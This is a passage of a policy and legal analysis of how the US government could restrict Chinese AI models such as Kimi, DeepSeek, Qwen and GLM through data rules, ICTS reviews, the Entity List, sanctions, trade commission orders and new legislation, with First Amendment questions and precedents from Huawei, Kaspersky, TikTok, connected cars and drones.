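The government could probably stop American companies from paying Moonshot or sending it sensitive data and, with more effort, stop US cloud companies from hosting its models. Stopping a company from running a copy of Kimi that it has already downloaded would be much harder. Existing laws mostly regulate dealings with foreign companies, and a company that runs a published file on its own server may not be dealing with anyone. Congress could extend the law to cover such use, but that would raise the question of whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers model weights, which no court has decided.

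### The data rule already in force

The Justice Department's data-security rule, 28 CFR Part 202, already limits how companies can use a Chinese developer's app or programming interface. The rule took effect in April 2025. It applies to sensitive data about Americans once a company exceeds a set amount within a year, such as health or financial records on more than 10,000 people, precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, or the genomes of more than 100 people. It also covers some government-related data in any amount.

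A company can't sell such data to a Chinese company. It can buy a service that gives a Chinese company access to the data, but only if it follows federal security requirements meant to keep the Chinese company from seeing the data in identifiable form. A hospital that wanted to send 20,000 patient records to DeepSeek's interface would struggle to comply, because a chatbot has to read a document to summarize it. Removing the names doesn't exempt the records, though thorough anonymization can be one way to meet the requirements.

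The hospital would risk a civil penalty of about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Anyone who broke the rule willfully could face a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. These penalties come from IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind the rule, and also apply to the ICTS rules and sanctions.

The same hospital could run DeepSeek's weights on its own servers without breaking the rule, because no Chinese company would get access to the records. A small firm with little sensitive data can still use DeepSeek's app. But the rule already comes close to banning the service DeepSeek hosts for any business that wants to process large amounts of customer data with it.

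### ICTS rules: one supplier or a whole category

The Commerce Department's best tool against Chinese models is an order Donald Trump signed in May 2019. CISA's *Executive Order 13873 on Securing the ICT and Services Supply Chain* explains that the order lets Commerce prohibit transactions in technology from suppliers that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over.

Commerce has to make one finding about the supplier and another about the danger. The first would be easy, because the regulations name China as a foreign adversary and Moonshot is based in Beijing. Commerce wouldn't have to prove that the Chinese government controls the company. For the second, Commerce has to find an undue risk of sabotage to American technology, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or any other "unacceptable risk" to national security or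 Americans' safety. The last category is broad enough to cover almost any serious concern, but Commerce still needs evidence of the risk.

The detailed regulations, 15 CFR Part 791, include AI among the technologies the U.S. Department of Commerce can review. Commerce's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2021) set up procedures to review transactions, "including classes of transactions", so the department can ban either one supplier or a whole category. It has already done both, banning Kaspersky and Chinese connected cars, according to Just Security.

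Commerce handles a ban on one supplier like a case against that company, and it is supposed to finish within 180 days unless it decides it needs longer. A ban on a whole category of products goes through ordinary rulemaking with public comment. That process took about ten months for the connected-car rule, from first notice to final version, which is quick for a federal rule.

The single-supplier ban is easier to defend because Commerce can build its evidence around one company, but customers could switch from Kimi to Qwen the next day. A category ban would prevent that, but Commerce would have to define a Chinese model and decide which derivatives count. The Atlantic Council article against a ban gives the example of a Chinese model that an American start-up improves and someone later hosts in Europe.

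Suppose Commerce wanted to stop US clouds from hosting Kimi K3. It would have to go through these steps:

1. Commerce opens a review and demands records from the hosts, including any agreement they have signed with Moonshot.
2. It confirms that hosting K3 is a transaction it can regulate. The executive order covers dealing in a technology and using it, but only where a foreign person has an interest in the property involved. K3 would pass more easily than most Chinese models, because large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence and asks almost nothing of hosts, so its interest is much thinner.
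3. It makes the finding of danger. CAISI's assessment of K3, which covered only hacking, would help little. Commerce would need new evidence on hijacking or backdoors, or it could rely on China's intelligence law as it relied on Russian law against Kaspersky.
4. It consults other agencies and issues an initial determination. Moonshot and the hosts get 30 days to object or to offer safeguards, such as running K3 only on isolated systems.
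5. After consulting the agencies again, Commerce publishes a final decision to allow the hosting, allow it with conditions or prohibit it. It would probably give hosts some months to move their customers.
6. Any host that carried on after the deadline would face the IEEPA penalties.

A start-up that rents K3 from an American cloud would lose access under this rule, while a bank with its own copy could keep using it. Commerce could try to go further, since the executive order also covers "use". It would then have to explain what danger remains on a server Moonshot can't reach, which is possible because weak resistance to hijacking stays in the weights wherever they run. It would also have to identify Moonshot's interest in a file that the bank got for free, which could be harder.

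The rule's weakest point would be its legal basis, which it shares with sanctions. The Congressional Research Service (2023) explains that the ICTS rules depend on IEEPA and are therefore subject to its exceptions. One of these, for informational materials, helped defeat Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

A court could also strike down the rule if the government has too little evidence to support it. In February and March 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote of the government's justification, "The record is slim." The law firm Jones Walker explains that the judge set the designation aside under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn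 unreasonable agency decisions. That case involved a different statute and an American company, and a judge would probably be more willing to believe accusations against Moonshot. Still, the ruling suggests that officials can't rely on a claim of national security to make up for missing evidence.

### The Entity List: why downloading GLM is different from selling to Zhipu

The government can add a company to the Entity List quickly, and the decision is hard to challenge, but the list restricts exports to the company, not Americans' use of its products. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which companies to add. It needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. It doesn't have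 to warn the company or ask for public comment.

The committee has to prove little to add a company to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that in late November Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips, without stating that any of them had done so. Apex, a Singapore unit of Alibaba, is one of the seven. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will fight the listing.

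Once a company is listed, nobody can send it anything covered by the Export Administration Regulations without a licence, which officials normally refuse. The regulations cover most American goods, software and unpublished technical information. Violations carry penalties similar to IEEPA's.

Commerce added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, saying that its AI research was helping to modernize China's military. The listing requires a licence when Zhipu is the buyer, recipient or end user, so it doesn't cover an American company that downloads Zhipu's GLM model. The download also falls outside the rules because GLM is published. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that section 734.7 of the export regulations excludes software that has been widely disseminated. Even the Biden administration's short-lived attempt to control exports of model weights left out open-weight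 models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*.

The listing still matters to companies that deal with Zhipu directly.

| Dealing with Zhipu or its models | Likely position under the Entity List |
|---|---|
| Download GLM and run it on a company server | Outside the licence requirement |
| Use GLM through an American cloud host | Outside, if nothing controlled goes to Zhipu |
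| Send ordinary questions to Zhipu's own interface | Probably outside, because most questions contain no controlled technology |
| Paste unpublished source code or engineering data into that interface | May be an export that needs a licence |
| Send Zhipu a private, improved version of GLM | Probably needs a licence |
| Publish the improved version for anyone to download | Probably outside, because published software is excluded |
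| Sell Zhipu American chips or software | Needs a licence |

In July, officials considered using export controls on imports, an idea Just Security called "puzzling." It has a partial precedent in Commerce's May 2025 warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without permission. Commerce could try a similar argument about a model that a Chinese lab trained on smuggled Nvidia chips. But unlike chips, published weights generally aren't covered by those rules, so Commerce would probably have to change the exclusion for published software first.

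Export controls work much better on closed models than on open ones. In June, Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after Commerce sent it a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use them. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality. According to Lawfare, such a letter takes effect at once, with no public comment. Kimi is an open model, and nobody can turn off the copies on other people's servers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still help with open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

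Even so, the legal basis for the June letter is doubtful. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a user who receives an answer from Fable never sees its weights or source code, so treating the answer as a "release" of the technology is a stretch. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, asked a federal court to overturn the order. A listed Chinese company would have a weaker case, because the regulations clearly let Commerce restrict exports to it and Congress exempted export controls from most review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

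### Sanctions and the exception for information

Sanctions could take effect within a day. To impose them, the president has to declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad, or rely on an emergency already in force. The Treasury then names the companies, freezes their property in the United States and forbids Americans to deal with them.

Congress has been encouraging the administration to use this power against distillation. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft bill by Representative Bill Huizenga that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian companies that improperly copy American models and consider sanctioning them and adding them to the Entity List. Huizenga later offered it as an amendment under the title *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*.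 The administration may not need the bill, because a law signed in January 2023 already calls for sanctions on foreigners who commit significant theft of American trade secrets. Officials would have to show that distillation qualifies.

Sanctions on Moonshot would stop American companies from paying for its service or signing the agreement that large hosts need for K3. It is much less certain that the sanctions would stop a company from running a free copy of K3.

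IEEPA lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest, but published software may not count as property. The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury couldn't block the service's unchangeable programs, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. Moonshot can't withdraw its published weights either, but it licenses them and can claim copyright, so it has a stronger claim to ownership than anyone had over Tornado Cash's programs. That claim is uncertain, because courts haven't settled whether copyright protects weights that a computer produced through training.

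The other obstacle is the Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988. It stops the president from using IEEPA to regulate, directly or indirectly, imports or exports of "information or informational materials", "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The Congressional Research Service (2023) traces the amendment to the government's seizure of magazines and books from abroad. In 2020, two federal judges relied on it to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok. They reasoned that the app's videos were informational materials and that banning the app would indirectly regulate them.

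Users of Kimi would need a different argument from the one made for TikTok, which carried videos between Americans and people abroad. A self-hosted copy of Kimi produces its answers in the United States and sends nothing across the border. The only import is the weights file, so users would have to argue that the file itself is information.

Challengers could point out that the amendment's examples include CD-ROMs, which often hold software. A published weights file is also a finished work, which helps them because the Treasury limits the exception to materials that already exist. The government would answer that nobody reads a trillion numbers, and that weights are a tool for producing information. It has already taken a similar position in the Justice Department's data rule, which limits its version of the exception to expressive material and excludes technical or functional data. The government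 probably has the better argument for a model that mostly writes code. But judges read the exception broadly in 2020, and since 2024 they have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

Legion's lawsuit could produce an early answer, because Legion argues that Fable is informational material. The case also tests how far IEEPA and the export-control statute reach, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

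In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA doesn't let the president impose tariffs. The ruling shows that the justices are willing to limit this law, but it would help Moonshot's customers only a little, because IEEPA never mentions tariffs but explicitly lets the president prohibit transactions.

### A new law, and Senator Hawley's version

Congress could avoid the Berman Amendment by creating a power that doesn't depend on IEEPA. The RESTRICT Act, a 2023 bill aimed partly at TikTok, would have done this for foreign technology generally, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress also wouldn't have to follow agency procedures or make a formal finding, but evidence of danger would help the law survive in court.

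The broadest proposal so far is the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, days after R1's release. It would prohibit anyone from importing AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced" in China. It would also ban exports of American AI technology to China, joint research with many Chinese institutions, and investment in Chinese AI companies. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison.

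If the bill became law, a person who then downloaded R1 could well be importing Chinese AI technology. The wording might also cover a research paper from a Beijing university or a free programming tool with Chinese contributors. The bill bans importing but doesn't expressly ban use, so a company that already had Qwen on its servers could argue that it was free to keep running it. The bill has not advanced, and it will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

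A law modeled on the TikTok statute would have a better chance in Congress and in court than a ban on private use. That statute set penalties for app stores and hosting companies but not for users, as The Nation (2025) pointed out. A similar law for AI could forbid American companies to host or sell access to models from named Chinese developers. It would end most commercial use without making it a crime for a student to run Qwen on a laptop.

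The TikTok statute is a poor fit for Chinese AI. It lets the president designate other apps from adversary countries, but only large ones on which users can see content from other users. DeepSeek's chatbot mostly shows people answers to their own questions, and a file of model weights isn't an app.

Congress can act quickly. The TikTok law took about seven weeks from introduction to signature. But most bills never pass, and the industry that signed the July letters would lobby hard against this one.

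### The trade commission and files that cross no border post

A company such as Anthropic could ask the International Trade Commission to exclude a Chinese model that relied on stolen trade secrets. This is the only route that doesn't depend on the administration's willingness to act, because the company would start the case. The company would have to prove the theft and show that imports based on it threaten to substantially injure an American industry. A case usually takes around a year and a half, and the president then has 60 days to veto the result on policy grounds.

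The main obstacle is *ClearCorrect*, the 2015 ruling that the commission has no power over electronic files. In that case, an American company received digital models of patients' teeth from Pakistan and used them to print dental aligners. The judges split two to one, and the full appeals court later declined to reconsider the ruling. Unless Congress or the Supreme Court changes that rule, the commission can't stop Airbnb from downloading Qwen.

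It could still act against a robot or laptop imported with a Chinese model installed. Customs officers would stop the goods at the border, and a company that violated an order to stop selling them could owe $100,000 a day or twice the goods' value. This could matter to manufacturers but would barely affect the customer service assistants and coding tools at the center of this debate.

### Are weights speech?

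Any of these measures could face a First Amendment challenge, and there would be few other grounds for challenging a new law. Moonshot, as a foreign company operating abroad, has no First Amendment rights, so an American start-up, cloud host or researcher would have to bring the case.

Challengers to a ban would probably begin with *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Congress had required the Post Office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card requesting it. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law because it burdened Americans' right to receive the mail. The ruling didn't depend on the foreign authors' rights. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, applies this right to AI, arguing that Americans may encounter ideas "regardless of source" and judge them for themselves.

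The challengers would also rely on *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech. It also held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. Courts are especially suspicious of such rules.

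*Bernstein* gives opponents of a ban less support than they sometimes claim. polispandit, in *Banning What Beats Us*, calls it the closest precedent for controlling published weights and writes that the government backed down after the ruling. The government did loosen its rules soon afterward, but the full court had already withdrawn the panel's decision to rehear the case, so the decision isn't binding. The panel had also stressed that it wasn't holding all software to be speech. It protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, and nobody uses Kimi's weights that way.

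Law professor Rozenshtein (2024) builds on that difference in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, arguing that weights "function primarily as machine-readable instructions". The closest ruling may be *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech but let the government restrict it for what it did. A judge could similarly protect whatever weights express and still allow a rule aimed at their security flaws.

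Others argue that the First Amendment protects the models because of their output. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) draws on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about what to show users as a form of editing. By this reasoning, a developer also edits when it chooses training data and decides how a model should answer. The argument is harder to apply to an unmodified Kimi, because the developer that made those choices is in Beijing. It works better for an American company that has retrained Qwen to remove propaganda, because that company has made editorial choices of its own.

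Critics reply that a model's answer may not be anyone's speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT calling Paul the best Beatle, which the user and everyone at OpenAI might disagree with. The article says that some AI laws could still be unconstitutional. Salib, another law professor, would give a model's outputs the weaker protection that courts give to listening and to tools such as loudspeakers. Even that protection could defeat a badly designed ban, because confiscating every loudspeaker would restrict speech.

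How a ban works could matter as much as whether model weights count as protected speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) doubt that the First Amendment protects weights but still classify restrictions on open release as a prior restraint. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the status of weights unclear and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. When the government reviews films or books before release, courts have long required such protections, including short deadlines and quick access to a judge. The proposals to test every model before it enters the market would need them too.

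### What the WeChat and TikTok cases add

The most recent rulings reached different results, largely because the facts were different. In September 2020 a federal judge in California blocked Trump's order against WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, on First Amendment grounds. Many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. The judge also found little evidence that a complete ban was necessary, and suggested narrower measures such as keeping WeChat off government devices.

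In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided in January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law that cut TikTok off from American app stores and hosting services unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. They used a fairly forgiving test, under which a law is valid if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't restrict much more speech than it needs to. The law met that test because TikTok collected a huge amount of data on 170 million American users, which the Chinese government might obtain. The Court emphasized that its ruling was narrow.

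A ban on DeepSeek's own app would probably survive under this decision, because the app also sends Americans' data to China. The decision would give much less support to a ban on running a copy of Kimi in an American data center, since no data reaches Moonshot. The government would have to defend that ban on other grounds, such as hijacking or the chance of a backdoor, and show why security rules for all models wouldn't be enough. Challengers could cite CAISI's finding that no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2.

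The government should be especially careful with evidence of political slant, such as CAISI's findings about Communist Party narratives, because it strengthens the political case for restrictions but could undermine the legal one. A judge who believed that officials had banned a model because of its answers about Taiwan would probably apply the strictest constitutional test, and the government would struggle to distinguish *Lamont*. The Congressional Research Service similarly warned that evidence that the government targeted an app for its viewpoint could lead to closer scrutiny. The Just Security proposal to include ideology in the standards for a trustworthy model could therefore weaken a restriction that might otherwise survive on security grounds.

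Amazon's Ergo strengthens the government's case for a ban. WeChat's users won in court partly because they had no substitute for the app, but a start-up that loses Kimi now has an American alternative. A ban would therefore burden users less, though a researcher who studies Chinese models could still argue that nothing replaces them.

Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. That seems right for a general ban, but the government has more room to impose a rule that covers only commercial hosting, names one developer and rests on published security tests. A restriction that avoids the Berman Amendment could still face a First Amendment challenge. John Costello, who oversaw the creation of the Commerce Department's office for examining foreign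 technology, called the amendment "a proxy for the First Amendment" in CNAS's *Why a broad US TikTok ban is unlikely to take effect soon*.

### Which route is fastest, and which is strongest

The routes that work fastest do the least to stop private use. This ranking compares the routes by speed and by strength, which means the chance of lawfully stopping American companies from using or hosting a model. A rank of 1 is the fastest or strongest. The times are rough estimates.

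| Route | Speed | Legal strength | Likely time | Could it reach a self-hosted copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA sanctions on a developer | 1 | 4 | Days | Doubtful |
| Entity List | 2 | 6 | Days to weeks | No |
| ICTS ban on one supplier | 3 | 2 | Six months or more | Possibly, but a hosting ban is safer |
| ICTS ban on a category | 4 | 3 | Ten months or more | Possibly, with more constitutional risk |
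| Trade commission order | 5 | 5 | About a year and a half | No, if the company downloaded it |
| New law | 6 | 1 | Seven weeks for TikTok; usually years or never | Yes, if Congress says so and the courts agree |

A new law ranks first for strength only if Congress writes it narrowly. Hawley's version would rank near the bottom. The Entity List ranks last because it doesn't regulate use, even though a listing would be very hard to overturn.

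An administration that wanted to act quickly could combine these measures by sanctioning Moonshot, which would end payments and hosting agreements, while starting an ICTS review of American hosts. Many hosts would probably drop K3 before the review finished. This approach would be easier to defend than a general ban, and it would not affect existing private copies.

Companies that wanted to fight a ban would sue immediately. In 2020, judges blocked the WeChat and TikTok orders around the time they were due to take effect. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that a federal judge generally can't issue an injunction protecting people who aren't part of the case. A judge can still suspend or set aside a federal rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, which may protect everyone. Even so, a start-up that relied on another company's lawsuit might not be covered by the ruling.

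## What happened with Huawei, Kaspersky, TikTok and connected cars

People on both sides of the argument over Chinese AI models cite the same few cases of restricted foreign technology. In most of them, the government took years to move from a first warning to a ban on private sales. When it did act, it stopped companies from supplying the product but let most customers keep using what they had. The cases are less useful for judging how likely a ban is, because people chose them knowing that a ban had followed.

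In the table, a "wider ban" means the first lasting federal rule against supplying a product, or new models of it, to private customers in general.

| Technology | First official warning | Federal purchasing ban | Wider ban | Time between the two bans | Notice before the wider ban applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE equipment | October 2012 | August 2018 | November 2022, new models only | 4 years 3 months | Almost none for new models; older ones stayed on sale until July 2026 |
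| Kaspersky antivirus | May 2017 | September 2017 | June 2024 | 6 years 9 months | 30 days for new sales, about 100 for updates |
| TikTok | Late 2019 | December 2022, for federal devices | April 2024 | 1 year 4 months | 270 days, then a year without enforcement |
| Connected cars | February 2024 | None | January 2025 | Not applicable | Software from model year 2027, hardware from model year 2030 |
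| Drones | August 2017 | December 2023 | December 2025, new models only | 2 years | One year |
| DeepSeek | April 2025 | July 2026 | None by early December 2026 | 4 months so far | Not applicable |

The wider ban came about ten years after the first warning for Huawei, eight for drones, seven for Kaspersky, four and a half for TikTok and less than one for cars. The starting dates are partly a matter of judgment, since officials often complain in private long before they publish anything.

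### Huawei and ZTE

In October 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks, and it urged private companies to buy from other suppliers. Sprint had already excluded both companies from a large contract in 2010, after the commerce secretary called its chief executive to express concern. In January 2018 AT&T dropped a plan to sell Huawei's phones after members of Congress complained. No law required either of these large carriers to do so. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, the carriers that kept buying were mostly small and rural, and they chose the equipment because it was affordable and worked.

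Congress passed the first broad purchasing ban in August 2018. Section 889 of the 2019 defense act stopped agencies from buying Huawei equipment from August 2019, and from contracting with companies that used it from August 2020. In May 2019, the Commerce Department also put Huawei on the Entity List. That cut the company off from American chips and Google's apps, but rural carriers could keep using the Huawei radios they owned, and Commerce issued temporary licenses for more than a year so that they could get maintenance.

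The wider ban came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to approve most electronic equipment before anyone can import or sell it. In November 2022 it stopped approving new models from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, but models it had already approved stayed on the market for almost four more years. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that the FCC proposed banning those models too on March 27, 2026, took comments until early May and issued the ban on June 26. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the ban took effect on July 16. People who already owned the equipment could keep using it.

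Subsidized carriers were the exception, because the government required them to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from their networks and promised to pay for the work. Techdirt's *Surprise* (2022) reported that the estimated cost had risen from $1.8 billion to $5.6 billion. The FCC later approved $4.98 billion, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026) reports that carriers were at first offered about 39.5% of their approved costs. Many couldn't finish the removal with that amount, so they kept running equipment that the government had called an unacceptable risk.

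Congress didn't cover the $3.08 billion shortfall until December 2024, when it let the FCC borrow the money. Most carriers then had until May 8, 2026 to finish. By mid-June, carriers had completed 53 of 126 projects, up from 13 in December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The FCC gave 30 providers more time (Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026)). One recipient, Level 3, has until May 2027, more than fourteen years after the House warning. The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 with money from a spectrum auction.

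Enforcement has been mild. The FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty for a company that twice refused to let inspectors in. A Utah provider that couldn't confirm it had properly destroyed its foreign equipment agreed to pay $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

The House chairmen use the $5 billion to show the cost of waiting. It is a poor guide to the cost of removing AI models, because much of it paid for new radios and the crews to install them. DoorDash's estimate of up to six months to replace one embedded Chinese model is a better guide. The delay caused by the funding gap is more relevant, because critical infrastructure companies could also wait years for money if Congress ever ordered them to remove Chinese models and promised to help pay.

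### Kaspersky

In May 2017 the heads of several intelligence agencies told a Senate committee that they wouldn't be comfortable with Kaspersky's software on their own computers. On September 13 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to find and remove it. Best Buy had stopped selling Kaspersky products a few days earlier, and Office Depot soon did the same. Both chains were reacting to news reports and official suspicion, and the products remained legal to sell for nearly seven more years.

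For the first four of those years, no one in government was publicly working on a sales ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) dates the start of the case to August 25, 2021, when the Justice Department asked Commerce to review Kaspersky's sales. Commerce sent the company a subpoena in May 2022, gave it an initial finding in October 2023 and announced the ban on June 20, 2024. The review took 34 months, compared with the ICTS rules' target of 180 days.

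The ban stopped Kaspersky from signing up new American customers after 30 days and from sending updates after about 100. The company said in July that it had stopped selling and would gradually close its American business (Kaspersky (2024)). Customers who kept the software faced no penalty, although the Bureau of Industry and Security said they did so at their own risk (*Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024)).

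Few users had much reason to keep Kaspersky's software, since antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. In September, Kaspersky remotely replaced its program on many American computers with UltraAV, and some customers found out only when the new program appeared. The Commerce Department had ended most use of Kaspersky in the United States without prohibiting anyone from using it. The same order against Moonshot, however, would leave every downloaded copy of Kimi working as well as before.

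### TikTok

Members of Congress asked for an intelligence assessment of TikTok in October 2019, and some companies acted before the government did. In July 2020 Wells Fargo told employees to delete the app from company phones. Amazon sent its staff a similar instruction, then withdrew it within hours and called it a mistake.

Donald Trump ordered a ban on TikTok in August 2020, judges blocked it, and Joe Biden withdrew it in June 2021. Congress banned TikTok from federal devices in December 2022. In April 2024 it passed a law giving ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, 270 days to sell the American business or face a ban. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on January 17, 2025, two days before it took effect.

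The government then declined to enforce it. On January 20 Trump told the Justice Department to take no action for 75 days, and he later extended the pause several times. The final extension moved the deadline from December 16, 2025 to January 23, 2026, according to Chain Store Age. Techdirt's *The TikTok ‘Ban’ Continues To Be One Of The Biggest Turds* (2025), a critical commentary, observed in November that the app was still widely available.

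Apple and Google were more cautious than the president. They removed TikTok from their app stores when the law took effect and didn't restore it until February 13, after the attorney general assured them in writing that they wouldn't be punished. The statute allowed penalties of up to $5,000 per user, and a later administration might have tried to collect. If Congress banned hosting Chinese models, American cloud companies would probably be just as cautious, and might drop Kimi even if the White House promised not to enforce the law.

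TikTok's American business changed hands on January 22, 2026, a day before the last deadline. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX together own 45% of it. ByteDance kept just under 20%, and Americans hold most of the seven board seats (Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*). Caixin Global (2026) reports that the company's American cloud environment is meant to secure the recommendation algorithm for US users.

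The government therefore accepted American ownership and servers as a remedy, even though ByteDance kept a stake. In July 2026 its lawyers concluded that federal employees could use the new TikTok on government devices, although Congress hadn't repealed the 2022 ban. An article in Techdirt's *tiktok ban* archive argues that that law, read plainly, still prohibits the app.

This outcome helps companies such as Airbnb that run Chinese models through American hosts. But Moonshot can't sell the American part of Kimi K3 the way ByteDance sold most of its American business. The nearest equivalent would be a version retrained and maintained by an American company, such as Composer 2, and it is unclear whether the government would consider that American enough.

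### Connected cars

The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Chinese technology in connected cars at the end of February 2024 and finished its rule in January 2025. This was by far the quickest of the bans, partly because there was little to remove. Tariffs had kept Chinese brands almost entirely out of the American market, and carmakers had time to replace the Chinese parts in their supply chains. The rule applies to software starting with model year 2027 cars, which went on sale during 2026, and to hardware starting with model year 2030.

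Just Security's testing plan treats the car rule as a model for restricting Chinese AI by category, but two of the rule's exclusions make it a weaker precedent for banning downloaded models. The rule exempts older software that no Chinese company has maintained or altered since March 2026. It also exempts open-source software, unless someone has modified it for proprietary purposes and kept the result private. The officials who wrote the rule evidently worried most about code that a Chinese supplier could still change.

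A copy of Qwen on an American server resembles the old, unmaintained code, but it might not qualify as open source, because the exclusion requires human-readable source code and people can't read a model's weights that way. A company that retrained Qwen on its own data and didn't release the new version would have an even weaker claim to the exclusion. If Commerce copied the car rule's wording, it could allow an unmodified download but prohibit the customized model that a business actually uses.

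### Drones in 2026

The Army told its units to stop using drones from DJI, the Chinese market leader, in August 2017, and Congress extended a purchasing ban to the whole government in December 2023. A bill to stop the sale of new Chinese models was left out of the defense act a year later (PetaPixel's *DJI’s Drones, Both Branded and Disguised* (2025)). Congress instead gave DJI and another Chinese maker, Autel, a year to get a national security agency to declare their products safe (TechSpot), but no agency carried out the review.

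Even before the deadline, DJI couldn't properly stock or sell new products in the United States for most of 2025 because customs officers were holding up its shipments, according to PetaPixel. On December 22 the FCC added all new foreign-made drones to its Covered List, a list of equipment it considers an unacceptable security risk and won't approve. The FCC (2025) said the decision wouldn't disrupt the use of drones it had already approved.

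Older DJI models were still legal to buy and fly in July 2026, but the FCC has been considering further limits. On July 17 it proposed to stop imports and sales of equipment it had already approved from nine smaller companies, most of them drone makers. The proposal wouldn't affect drones people already own (sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026)). Four days later the agency asked for comments on a similar ban covering foreign drones with military uses, including those that carry thermal cameras or weigh at least 55 pounds (FCC (2026)). It has exempted toy drones and some models that the Pentagon has cleared.

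DJI is separately fighting its place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Godoy and Freifeld (2026), in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*, report that in August an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the case. The appeals court found no public explanation of why the Pentagon thinks DJI contributes to China's defense industry. The listing remained in place in the meantime, and a broader ban on the Pentagon's indirect purchases takes effect in 2027.

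DroneXL expects the FCC to act against the older DJI models eventually and advises pilots to buy spare batteries while they can. A company that depends on a Chinese model can prepare much more cheaply by keeping its own copy of the weights and their licence. This protects it from a hosting ban only if it has or can rent computers powerful enough to run the model.

### Technologies that Washington warned about and didn't ban

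A fair test of these precedents should include products that stayed on the market despite official warnings, and Lenovo's computers are the clearest example. In 2006 the State Department kept about 16,000 of the Chinese company's computers off its classified networks after members of Congress objected to the purchase. The Pentagon's inspector general was still warning about Lenovo in 2019. American businesses kept buying its laptops in large numbers, and no general ban followed.

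WeChat came closer to being banned. Trump tried to ban it in the same week as TikTok, but a judge blocked the order and Biden later withdrew it. Congress never passed a law against WeChat as it did against TikTok. Officials have also warned for years that Chinese-made port cranes could help China spy on American ports or disrupt them, and the Coast Guard has imposed security requirements on ports that use them. But ports couldn't easily do without the cranes, because one Chinese company supplied most of those in use and American manufacturers made almost none.

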